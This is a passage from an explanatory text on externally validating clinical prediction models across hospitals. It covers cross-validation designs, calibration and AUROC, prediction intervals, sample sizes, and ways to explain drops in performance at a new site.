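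Testing the unchanged model at many hospitals, as Lyons and colleagues did with the Epic model, gives both the average and the spread of its performance, but the hospitals may all be of one kind. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this weakness in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, using a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer from a patient's age and a blood marker. They resampled real patients' records to create a development dataset of 2,263 women at ten specialist centres, where 43% had cancer. The model's predictions were accurate at another specialist centre. In general hospitals, where 17% had cancer, it predicted 3,126 cancers, but there were only 1,629. Testing at more specialist centres would not have revealed this overestimation.

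Wynants and colleagues reviewed 50 randomly chosen studies that developed cardiovascular models with data from more than one centre. Only 27 described the type of centre, and 13 of those used only academic or other specialist hospitals. Ten of the 50 studies included an external validation, always in a setting similar to the original one.

### Internal-external cross-validation

Developers who have data from several hospitals don't have to finish the model before they test it elsewhere. In internal-external cross-validation, they

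1. set aside all the patients from one hospital;
2. build the model on the patients from all the other hospitals;
3. apply it to the hospital they set aside, and record its discrimination and calibration there;
4. repeat the process until every hospital has been left out once;
5. combine the results, and build the final model on everybody.

In *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) tested models for predicting heart failure on data from 871,687 people, 43,987 of whom developed it. The data came from 225 English general practices, which take the place of hospitals here. Each model was trained on 224 practices and tested on the remaining one, and this was repeated until every practice had been left out once.

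The researchers compared eight ways of building the model. With four inputs (age, sex, smoking and ethnicity), the average c-statistic was 0.79. The c-statistic is another name for the AUROC, or for its equivalent when researchers follow patients over time. Adding deprivation, body mass index, creatinine and cholesterol raised the average to 0.81. Allowing for curved effects and interactions between inputs, with 66 coefficients in all, didn't raise it further, and made calibration vary more between practices unless the researchers used a method that shrinks the coefficients toward zero.

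This result favours simple models, but missing data may partly explain it. Smoking status and three of the four added inputs were missing for at least 60% of people, and the gaps were filled with a method that assumed straight-line relationships. However, the result was much the same in a second dataset with little missing data, from a trial of 16,280 stroke patients in 14 countries. There, an ordinary bootstrap made the models with more inputs look better, but internal-external cross-validation showed that their discrimination also varied more between countries.

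The method uses data efficiently, since every hospital contributes to both building and testing the model. If performance is consistent across the datasets, *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* recommends using all of them for the final model. If performance is poor in some, it suggests that those populations may warrant exclusion. Exclusion is only safe if the developers also state that the model isn't meant for such places, because otherwise they have just removed the bad results from the average.

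Internal-external cross-validation tests a way of building models and does not test the final model on new patients. This hardly matters with 225 practices, because leaving one out changes the model very little. It matters more with six hospitals, because leaving out the largest may remove more than a quarter of the data. The hospitals also usually belong to one project with shared definitions, so a new hospital may differ from them more than they differ from each other.

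Only one of the 50 studies in Wynants and colleagues' review used this design, and 39 ignored that their patients came from different centres.

### Measuring each hospital separately

A single AUROC calculated from all hospitals' test patients combined can be badly misleading. Suppose a network can recognise the hospital, like the one in Zech and colleagues' X-ray study, but cannot detect pneumonia. If 30% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 1% at another of the same size, its AUROC is 0.5 within each hospital but 0.78 in the combined data. The separate figures are the relevant ones because clinicians compare patients within their own hospital.

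Researchers calculate each performance measure separately for each hospital. Besides the AUROC, they usually report two measures of calibration, both based on the logit of the predicted risk. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

Calibration-in-the-large shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. It is the amount one must add to every logit to make the average prediction correct, so the ideal value is 0. At a hospital where it is 0.5, the true odds are about 1.65 times the predicted odds, so patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of about 29%. Some researchers instead report the ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E ratio), which should be 1.

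The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme. Researchers fit a line that relates the logit of the actual risk to the logit of the predicted risk, and the ideal slope is 1. If the slope is 0.5 and there is no other error, 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the outcome, as do 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. A slope below 1 is typical of an overfitted model.

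### Combining the results

Suppose researchers test a model at six hospitals and find AUROCs of 0.73, 0.78, 0.79, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.86. Each has a standard error of 0.02, which is the typical size of the error that comes from having a limited number of patients. The average is 0.80. A random-effects model treats each result as the sum of three parts:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here y is the observed AUROC at hospital i, μ is the average AUROC over all hospitals of this kind, u is the difference between the hospital's true AUROC and μ, and e is sampling error. The standard deviation of u across hospitals is τ. If τ were zero, the model would perform equally well at every hospital, and the six results would differ only because of sampling error.

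The variance of the six results is 0.0020. Sampling error accounts for 0.02² = 0.0004 of it, which leaves 0.0016 for real differences between hospitals, so τ is √0.0016 = 0.04. The standard error of the average is √(0.0020/6), or about 0.018.

The random-effects model weights each hospital by 1/(τ² + s²), where s is the hospital's standard error. Large hospitals count for more, but not overwhelmingly. If τ were zero, a hospital with a standard error of 0.01 would count 16 times as much as one with a standard error of 0.04. With a τ of 0.04, it counts less than twice as much, because even a perfect measurement at one hospital is only one sample of how performance varies between hospitals.

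Many papers report I² instead of τ. I² is the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between hospitals, here 0.0016/0.0020, or 80%. It also depends on the number of patients, though people often misread it as the size of the differences. If each of the six hospitals had four times as many patients, the standard errors would halve and I² would rise to 94%, although the hospitals would differ as much as before. If each had a quarter as many, I² would fall to 50%. τ is more useful because it is in the same units as the AUROC and doesn't depend on the number of patients in this way.

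### What to expect at a new hospital

The usual 95% confidence interval for the average in this example is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.018, or about 0.76 to 0.84. This interval describes only how precisely the researchers know the average, so it doesn't give a manager at a seventh hospital the range to expect there. With results from hundreds of hospitals, the interval would become very narrow, even though performance would still vary between hospitals.

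The manager needs the prediction interval, which adds the variation between hospitals to the uncertainty about the average:

$$0.80 \pm 2.776 \times \sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.018^2}$$

This gives about 0.68 to 0.92. The multiplier comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of hospitals. It is 2.776 instead of 1.96 because six hospitals give only a rough estimate of τ. Under the same assumptions, the AUROC at the seventh hospital has about a one in six chance of being below 0.75, even though 0.75 lies outside the confidence interval.

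Adding patients at the same six hospitals would barely narrow the prediction interval. With four times as many at each, it would still be 0.68 to 0.92 to two decimal places. Spreading that larger total over 24 hospitals, with the original number of patients at each, would narrow it to about 0.71 to 0.89, if the average and τ stayed the same.

The larger problem with six hospitals is that they don't give a precise estimate of τ. If the real departures follow a normal distribution, the six results in this example are compatible with any τ from about 0.02 to 0.11. The model performs almost equally well everywhere if τ is at the low end of that range, but would be close to useless at some hospitals if τ is at the high end. With 24 hospitals, the range would be about 0.03 to 0.06. A prediction interval from a handful of hospitals is therefore a rough guide, and it also assumes that the new hospital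 resembles those in the study.

The example uses the AUROC directly to keep the arithmetic simple, but analysts usually prefer to do the calculation on the logit scale and convert the result back. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, but the formula above would give an upper limit of 1.05 if the average were 0.93. Using the logit scale changes the interval for the six hospitals to roughly 0.65 to 0.90, which extends further below the average than above it.

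Takada and colleagues did it this way. For their model with eight inputs, the average c-statistic of 0.808 has a logit of 1.437, and τ on that scale was 0.156. The results were:

| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.808 | 0.804–0.812 | 0.756–0.852 |
| O:E ratio at five years | 0.950 | 0.922–0.977 | 0.640–1.408 |
| Calibration slope | 1.023 | 1.007–1.039 | 0.833–1.214 |

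With 225 practices, the averages are very precise and τ can be estimated well. Discrimination would be acceptable at almost any practice. The O:E ratio is more worrying. On average, the model predicted slightly too many cases, an error few doctors would notice. But at a new practice, it could plausibly predict over 50% more cases than occur (a ratio of 0.64), or 41% more cases could occur than it predicted (a ratio of 1.41). Takada and colleagues conclude that local updating may be unavoidable however much data the developers have.

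### Stable ranking with unstable calibration

A Dutch study of high-risk pregnancies shows the same contrast with fewer sites. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* (van de Meent, Bel and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for pregnancies in which the fetus fails to grow as it should before 32 weeks. The model predicts whether the baby will die or have a serious complication before leaving hospital. The study used data on 1,453 pregnancies at six hospitals, with internal-external cross-validation as a secondary check.

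The average AUROC was 0.82 and the average calibration slope was 0.95, with an I² of 0% for both. The average calibration-in-the-large was close to ideal, at 0.04, but its I² was 83.4% and its confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.50. If the model gives a group of patients a risk of 38.5%, the overall rate in the study, their actual risk at an average hospital could therefore be from about 29% to 51%. This range matters because the model is meant to help parents decide about treatment.

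Most of the variation came from one hospital, Groningen, which had 147 pregnancies. Among the three largest hospitals, I² for calibration-in-the-large was 0%. van de Meent and colleagues suggest that Groningen's small numbers may explain its unusual result. That is not very convincing, because I² already accounts for the larger sampling error of small hospitals. Groningen's patients, care or records may have differed from those at the other hospitals, but one hospital is too little evidence to support an explanation.

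The two values of 0% also deserve caution. Each of the six hospitals contributed between 60 and 416 pregnancies, so the standard error of the AUROC would have been about 0.02 at the largest hospital and 0.06 at the smallest. The analysis could easily miss real differences of a few hundredths. The researchers also seem to have chosen the model's 14 inputs using all six hospitals before they began leaving hospitals out. If so, each hospital's data had some influence on the model tested there.

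### When the results come from different models

Prediction intervals also appear in reviews that combine many models, where they mean something else. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 models for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The reviewers added prediction intervals partly because I² is often close to 100% in large samples and then no longer distinguishes important from trivial variation.

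Seven of the models, from six studies, had been externally validated. Their average sensitivity (the share of women with pre-eclampsia whom the model identified) was 0.68, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.83 and a prediction interval of 0.25 to 0.94. Liu and colleagues warn that in the worst case a model could miss 75% of women with the condition.

The warning is fair for somebody starting to use an unfamiliar pre-eclampsia model. But the interval doesn't describe how any single model would vary between hospitals, since the seven models differ in their inputs, algorithms, alarm thresholds and the stage of pregnancy at which they apply. The thresholds differ because Liu and colleagues used whichever one each study had called optimal. Two of the seven models came from the same study, one with a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.99, and the other with 0.63 and 0.93. At least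 part of that difference probably reflects how readily each model raises an alarm.

Liu and colleagues tested all 31 models for such a threshold effect and found no significant one, so they attribute most of the variation to other causes. But a real effect could be hard to detect among 31 very different models. The interval is also wide because seven results give a poor estimate of τ. The seven models' listed sensitivities range only from 0.47 to 0.88.

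### How many patients does each hospital need?

The old rule of thumb for the sample size of a validation study counts events, meaning patients who have the outcome. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset to see how well the performance of six published models could be measured at each size. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

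A fixed number of events doesn't guarantee a precise answer, and Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, concluded that calculations tailored to the study by simulation are more reliable. The approach that has since become standard, from Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, begins with the precision that researchers want. They choose a target width for the confidence interval of each measure, calculate the number of patients that each target requires, and use the largest number. For the O:E ratio the formula is short:

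$$SE(\ln(O/E)) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\phi}{N\phi}}$$

Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have sepsis and that the model is perfectly calibrated. A test on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 1.20 for the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E). To narrow this to between 0.90 and 1.11, the hospital needs about 3,460 patients. Estimating the AUROC takes fewer patients. If it is 0.80, about 840 are enough for an interval 0.1 wide.

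Hospitals often have far fewer patients than a validation needs. Van de Meent and colleagues calculated that they needed 352 pregnancies to validate the AUROC, 848 for the O:E ratio and 1,816 for the calibration slope. Their largest hospital had 416, so they describe their results for individual hospitals as no more than an impression. In Wynants and colleagues' review, the median number of patients per centre was 133. Data from a small hospital give only an imprecise estimate of the model's performance there, but they can still contribute to estimates of the average and of τ, because the random-effects model allows for sampling error.

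To plan a validation study with Riley and colleagues' method, researchers must assume a value for the model's true performance at the new hospital, which is what the study is meant to measure. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues replace this single value with a range of plausible ones, based on earlier studies. A computer draws a value from this range, simulates a validation study of a given size, records how wide the confidence intervals are, and repeats the process many times.

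Researchers can then choose a sample size that gives the desired interval width on average, or one that gives it in, say, 90% of simulated studies. The second rule requires more patients but protects against an unlucky sample. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also propose choosing the sample size by how much the study would improve the decision about whether to use the model. For a model that predicts deterioration in patients with COVID-19, this approach required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

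These calculations all concern precision within one population, and none determines how many hospitals a study needs. A study of 5,000 patients from one hospital could satisfy every criterion and still provide no estimate of τ.

### Uncertainty from the model and from the test

A confidence interval from an external validation normally treats the model as fixed. Yet developers who repeated their work with a different sample of patients would get somewhat different coefficients, and so a different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose including this second source of uncertainty and reporting how much each source contributes:

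$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_V^2, \qquad M^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_T^2}, \qquad V^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

The total variance of a performance measure is the sum of a model part and a validation part. To estimate them, analysts draw thousands of alternative sets of coefficients, all compatible with the development data, and apply each model to the same validation patients. The model part is the variance of the measure across these models. The validation part is the measure's sampling variance, averaged over the same models.

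Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried this with data from GUSTO, a large trial of heart attack patients. They built a model to predict death within 30 days using 1,231 patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 patients from another. Just under 100 patients died in each group.

| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval with model uncertainty | Model share (M²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038–0.054 | 0.037–0.055 | 12% |
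| c-statistic | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.72–0.84 | 36% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91–1.34 | 0.67–1.58 | 78% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Almost all the uncertainty about it came from the limited number of validation patients. Uncertainty about the calibration slope came mostly from the limited development sample, so adding validation patients would have helped much less than enlarging that sample. For net benefit, the share of the uncertainty due to the model fell from 58% at a treatment threshold of 2% to 26% at a threshold of 10%.

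These shares are specific to this example and would change with the size of either sample. When the researchers varied both sizes using the full dataset of 40,830 patients, the c-statistic and the Brier score still depended mostly on the size of the validation sample, while the calibration measures depended about equally on both.

Whether the model part matters to a hospital depends on what the hospital is getting. If it buys a finished formula, the coefficients are fixed, and the usual interval describes how well that formula works there. Sadatsafavi and colleagues accept that hospitals must assess the model they will use, but argue that developers often revise successful models, so a guideline committee that adopts a model because it tested well may find that the next version performs differently. The argument is stronger for products like the second Epic sepsis model, because local refitting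 gives each new hospital new coefficients from the start.

The method also requires developers to publish how uncertain their coefficients are, which many don't do. The wider interval covers uncertainty from the two samples of patients, but it is still not a prediction interval, because a test in a single region cannot provide the τ needed to predict performance at a hospital elsewhere.

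## What does a drop in performance at a new hospital show?

Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.80 at the hospital that supplied its data and 0.72 at another. The model may be faulty, but it is also possible that the second hospital's patients are harder to rank, that its staff measure or define things differently, or that the original 0.80 was too high. Part of the gap may also be chance. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, the two results will differ by more than 0.055 about one time in 20 even when the model performs equally well at both hospitals.

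*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) divides the other causes into experimental and inherent ones. The experimental causes, which careful researchers can avoid, are overfitting, information leaks, mismatched definitions (which contributed to the first Epic sepsis model's poor results), and using a model to answer a question it doesn't address. The inherent causes, which come with clinical data, are differences between hospitals in how common the causes of a disease are and in how staff observe patients and record data.

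An information leak is a clue in the training data that clinicians won't have when they use the model. Suppose developers use records from admission until sepsis begins for patients who develop it, but until discharge for everyone else. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then mark a patient as free of sepsis. This inflates the AUROC at the first hospital, so the AUROC will fall at a second hospital if researchers there prepare the data properly. If they repeat the mistake, the AUROC may stay high even though the model is of little use at either hospital.

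### When the patients differ but the model is right

The AUROC can fall even if every prediction is correct. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk of 10%, 30% or 50%, and these are the true risks at both hospitals:

| Predicted and true risk | Share of patients at hospital A | Share of patients at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at hospitals A and B, and 30% of patients at each hospital have the outcome. But its AUROC is 0.73 at A and 0.59 at B, because most of B's patients have the same risk and no model with these inputs could rank them.

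This makes a lower AUROC hard to interpret. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* reports that a model for predicting falls had an AUROC of 0.825 in the older people it was developed on, 0.777 in working-age patients of a mental health service, and 0.696 in those with learning disabilities. It suggests that the model may need extra predictors for people with learning disabilities. The AUROC alone can't establish this, because the same drop could occur if the risk of falling varied less among these patients.

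An unchanged result can be just as misleading. In the earlier example, the model erred on 20% of elderly patients and 5% of everyone else, so its overall error was 9.5% at a hospital where 30% of patients were elderly. At a hospital where only 10% are elderly, the model could err on 27.5% of elderly patients and 7.5% of everyone else and still have an overall error of 9.5%. It would be worse for both groups, but the smaller share of elderly patients would hide the decline. Performance may also stay the same because the two hospitals are very similar.

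### Can a classifier tell the two hospitals apart?

Before interpreting a result, researchers need to know how much the patients differ. Comparing ages, diagnoses and test results one at a time doesn't give an overall answer. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes pooling the patients from the development and validation datasets and fitting a second model, the membership model, to predict which dataset each patient came from. Its inputs are the original model's predictors and the outcome. If its c-statistic is close to 0.5, the datasets are nearly indistinguishable, and the external validation mostly tests reproducibility. A higher value means the validation tests transportability.

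Debray and colleagues also compare the logits of the predicted risks in the two datasets. If the logits are more spread out at the new hospital, the AUROC will tend to rise, as it would when moving from hospital B to hospital A above. A different average logit suggests that the outcome is more or less common there, which may affect calibration.

They tried this on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Its eight predictors include recent surgery, cancer, calf swelling and the result of a D-dimer blood test.

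| Dataset | Patients | With thrombosis | Membership c-statistic | Model's c-statistic | Calibration-in-the-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 | 0 |
| Validation 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Validation 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Validation 3, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

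The membership model could barely distinguish the patients in validation 1 from the development patients, so the prediction model's c-statistic of 0.76 is evidence of reproducibility. In the other two validations, the patients were clearly different and their predicted risks were more spread out, and the prediction model's c-statistic rose, as expected.

But a low membership c-statistic doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In validation 1, the true odds of thrombosis were about 40% lower than predicted. A difference in thrombosis frequency of 22% versus 16% would, by itself, give a membership model a c-statistic of only 0.53, so the method can easily miss a difference large enough to spoil calibration.

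Validation 3 had the best discrimination and the worst calibration. The true odds were about 1.9 times the predicted odds. Debray and colleagues suspect that the prediction model lacks predictors that matter in secondary care. The membership model can't detect missing predictors, since it compares patients only on the variables it includes. It also normally requires individual patients' records from both places, and a researcher testing somebody else's model often doesn't have the development data.

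### Splitting the change into parts

To find out how much of a drop is due to differences between the patients, researchers can reweight the new hospital's patients to resemble the development patients and then measure performance again. Any part of the gap that disappears is due to the recorded differences between the two groups. At the *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* symposium, de Jong and colleagues proposed standardising the c-statistic in this way to separate the effect of case mix from that of wrong coefficients.

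Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, reweight both datasets instead. To ensure overlap, they compare the hospitals on a shared mix S, made up mostly of patients who are common at both. Let R_A(x) be the model's average error at hospital A on patients with characteristics x, and R_B(x) the same at B. The total change from A to B is then

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_A]-E_A[R_A]}_{\text{patients, A to shared mix}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_B-R_A]}_{\text{relation to outcome}}+\underbrace{E_B[R_B]-E_S[R_B]}_{\text{patients, shared mix to B}}$$

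where E_A, E_S and E_B are averages over A's patients, the shared mix and B's patients. To estimate the three parts, an analyst

1. measures the model's average error at each hospital;
2. trains a classifier to predict from the predictors alone which hospital a patient came from;
3. weights each of A's patients by the classifier's probability that the patient came from B, and the reverse for B's patients (with an adjustment if one dataset is larger);
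4. calculates the weighted average error at each hospital, and takes the differences.

Patients whom the classifier confidently assigns to the right hospital get little weight, because they have few counterparts at the other.

In a variation on the earlier example, the elderly patients at B are frailer, so the model errs on 25% of them instead of 20%. Its error rate for everyone else is still 5% at both hospitals. In the shared mix, 44% of patients are elderly.

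| Mix of patients | Overall error with A's error rates | Overall error with B's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A's (30% elderly) | 9.5% | – |
| Shared (44% elderly) | 11.6% | 13.8% |
| B's (60% elderly) | – | 17.0% |

The error rises by 7.5 percentage points in total. The change in patients accounts for 5.3 points (2.1 + 3.2), and the changed relation between predictors and outcome accounts for the other 2.2.

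Each part of the drop has a different remedy. If the model does badly on patients who are common at both hospitals but more so at B, Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting A's data and refitting the model. If it does badly on patients whom A rarely treats, developers need data on more of them. If the relation between the predictors and the outcome has changed, developers may need new predictors, or enough data from B to train a new model.

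*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler two-part formula, which changes the mix of patients all the way to B's before changing the error rates. In the example, this attributes 4.5 points to the patients (from 9.5% to 14%) and 3 points to the relation (from 14% to 17%). Both answers are valid, so the share of a drop attributed to case mix depends partly on the formula. The method then searches for subgroups that lose a lot of performance and are above a minimum size, which a domain expert chooses beforehand. In the example, it should find the elderly, who account for the whole effect of the changed relation.

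An unrecorded difference between patients can also look like a changed relation between predictors and outcome. Cai and colleagues showed this by training a model on census data to predict who had a job in West Virginia, where it was right for 70% of people, and testing it in Maryland, where it was right for 61%. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the drop to the relation between predictors and outcome. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginians, it was right for 70% of people in Maryland. In the hospital example, the elderly patients at B were frailer, and if the records included frailty, the 2.2 points might be attributed to the difference in patients instead.

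### Similar and dissimilar patients at five Dutch hospitals

The split requires a performance measure averaged over patients, such as the error rate or the Brier score. The AUROC can't be split this way because it compares pairs of patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score to compare performance on new patients who resemble the development patients with performance on those who don't.

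Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that what a result means depends on where clinicians will use the model. For use at the original hospitals, they ask whether the model performs as before on outside patients reweighted to match the original ones, and how quickly performance declines as patients become less similar. For use at the new hospital, they ask how it performs on patients there who are similar to the original ones and on those who are not, in their actual proportions. Studies often leave the intended setting unclear. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* examined 90 publications and found that about a third of the quantities that studies directly set out to estimate were vaguely defined.

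To measure similarity, they use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. After training on the development patients, it reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures dissimilarity. Developers can train an autoencoder once and share it without sharing patient records, whereas a membership model needs both datasets each time. But reweighting depends on how often each kind of patient occurs, which a similarity score doesn't measure, so the match may be imperfect.

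The test used a Dutch registry of patients who had a narrowed heart valve replaced through a catheter. The five largest hospitals had 10,693 patients, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days. The researchers used internal-external cross-validation. They built each logistic regression on 80% of the patients from four hospitals, then compared its performance on the remaining 20% with its performance at the fifth hospital.

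| Hospital left out | Gap in the ordinary external test | Gap after matching to the development patients | Share of dissimilar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Small or none | Substantial |
| 2 | None reported | – | Small |
| 3 | Yes | Small or none | Small |
| 4 | Yes | Small or none | Substantial |
| 5 | Yes | Larger than elsewhere | Substantial |

At every hospital, the Brier score was markedly worse for the dissimilar patients. At hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less similar, then sharply in the least similar tenth. An ordinary external validation would have suggested that this model doesn't carry over well to new hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that it is still suitable for the four hospitals that supplied its data, as long as software flags very unusual patients and withholds their predictions.

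There were few deaths for such detailed conclusions. Hospital 4 had about 78, an average of eight in each tenth of its patients. The Brier score also depends on how common death is. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would score 0.026 at hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, and 0.037 at hospital 4, where 3.9% did. Unusual patients may well die more often, which would worsen their Brier scores even if the model ranked them by risk as well as it ranked other patients. The AUROC doesn't depend on the death rate in this way, and it also differed between the similar and dissimilar groups, so the death rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

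Matching raised hospital 5's death rate only from 2.7% to 2.8%, still below the 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded characteristics may have had a different risk of death there. If so, the reason could be better care, patients who were healthier in ways that weren't recorded, or different measurement, although the hospitals share a registry with common definitions. The difference could also be chance, since hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths and a rate of 3.4% would have meant about 57. The weights depend only on the predictors, so the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

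### Do the predictors cause the outcome, or the reverse?

Another way to interpret a drop is to use causal knowledge to predict which performance measures should change when only the patients do. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, with no change in how those causes produce their effects.

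In prognosis, the predictors are often causes of the outcome, as when age and cholesterol contribute to heart attacks. A change in case mix then alters P(X) but not P(Y|X). Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated. Its AUROC can still rise or fall, as it did between hospitals A and B when every predicted risk was correct.

In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings, as when a heart attack causes chest pain and changes in the electrocardiogram. A change in case mix then alters how common the disease is, P(Y), but not the findings in people with and without it, P(X|Y). Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC depend only on P(X|Y), so they stay the same, but the predicted risks become wrong.

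Suppose a diagnostic model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 10% of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model correctly flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who aren't. Its positive predictive value, the percentage of flagged patients who are ill, is 80/170, or 47%. If only 2% have the disease, the model correctly flags 16 of 20 and wrongly flags 98 of 980, so its positive predictive value is 16/114, or 14%. A model that still gave flagged patients a 47% risk would overstate their risk more than threefold, even though its AUROC hadn't changed.

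On this account, a lower AUROC is no reason to refit a prognostic model that is still well calibrated, but poor calibration calls for investigation. For a diagnostic model, poor calibration is expected where the disease's prevalence differs from that in the training data, and a lower AUROC is the warning sign.

These rules depend on strong assumptions, and many clinical models use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors. The thrombosis model uses surgery and cancer, which help cause clots, as well as swelling and D-dimer, which result from them. Its c-statistic ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, and its calibration also changed. Even when every predictor is an effect, P(X|Y) may differ between hospitals, because a specialist centre may see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Van Amsterdam acknowledges this problem, known as the spectrum effect.

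Variables missing from the model are a problem for prognosis too. Takada and colleagues' heart failure model and the fetal growth model are both prognostic, but their discrimination was more stable than their calibration, the opposite of what the account predicts when only case mix changes. Van Amsterdam would explain this by saying that something outside the model also differed. That is plausible, but an analyst who can always appeal to unmeasured variables can't easily discover that the account is wrong.

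Direct evidence for the theory is limited. Van Amsterdam used a registry of cardiovascular models to compare each model's original AUROC with its AUROC in later validations. The variance of the relative change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and those covered just 11 models. The registry had no usable data on calibration, so the study could not test the half of the theory that concerns it.

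Van Amsterdam also argues that if discrimination and calibration both stay the same, the hospitals can't have differed in any important way, so stability in only one of the two is better evidence of robustness. This is a useful warning against being reassured by results from similar hospitals, but stability in both doesn't prove that the hospitals were similar. His footnote describes shifts in the distribution of risks that cancel out and leave the AUROC unchanged, and small studies can easily miss real changes.

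### Records of care as well as disease

Lasko and colleagues' main argument challenges any attempt to divide a drop in performance neatly into a part due to differences in patients and a part due to differences in disease. Everything a model uses depends on how the hospital tests patients and records the results, so in a causal graph "hospital" points to the recorded observations as well as to the causes of disease. Van Amsterdam accepts that if the hospital directly affects the effect variable, neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) is guaranteed to stay the same between hospitals, and his rules no longer apply.

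Lasko and colleagues conclude that researchers should expect all clinical models of this kind to have trouble at new hospitals. They also doubt that removing the unstable variables would help, because nearly every recorded variable is unstable to some degree and little would be left to predict with. However, the models for surgical transfusion and for death in intensive care performed well elsewhere, which is evidence that the instability is sometimes too small to matter. Lasko and colleagues say they know of no experiment that measures how much of the problem comes from avoidable errors and how much from clinical practice.

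They propose splitting the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each hospital, would estimate the patient's underlying condition from the local records. A disease model, shared by all hospitals, would make the prediction from that condition. They know of no full implementation, but a system built by De Fauw and colleagues comes close. It reads three-dimensional scans of the retina to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. One network maps the layers of tissue in the scan, and another uses the map to recommend a referral. The system's error rate was 5.5% on scans like those it was trained on and 46% on scans from another type of scanner. Retraining only the mapping network on the new scanner's images cut the error rate on those images to 3%.

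This result also helps explain the original drop, because retraining the mapping alone would probably not have helped so much if the disease had looked different in the new patients. It is stronger evidence than a statistical split because the researchers changed one part of the system and kept the other fixed. They could do this because they knew what the intermediate step should be and experts could label the tissue layers, but no equivalent map exists for most of what a hospital record contains.

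### When clinicians act on the predictions

Treatment affects outcomes, so a model's results also depend on what clinicians do. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted death among hospital patients with pneumonia. Its developers hoped it would show who could safely be sent home. Patients with asthma were more likely to survive than others because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care. The model's prediction of lower risk was right for patients who received that care, but using it to send them home would have been dangerous.

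A model that guides treatment can also affect its own test results, as a sepsis alert may. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

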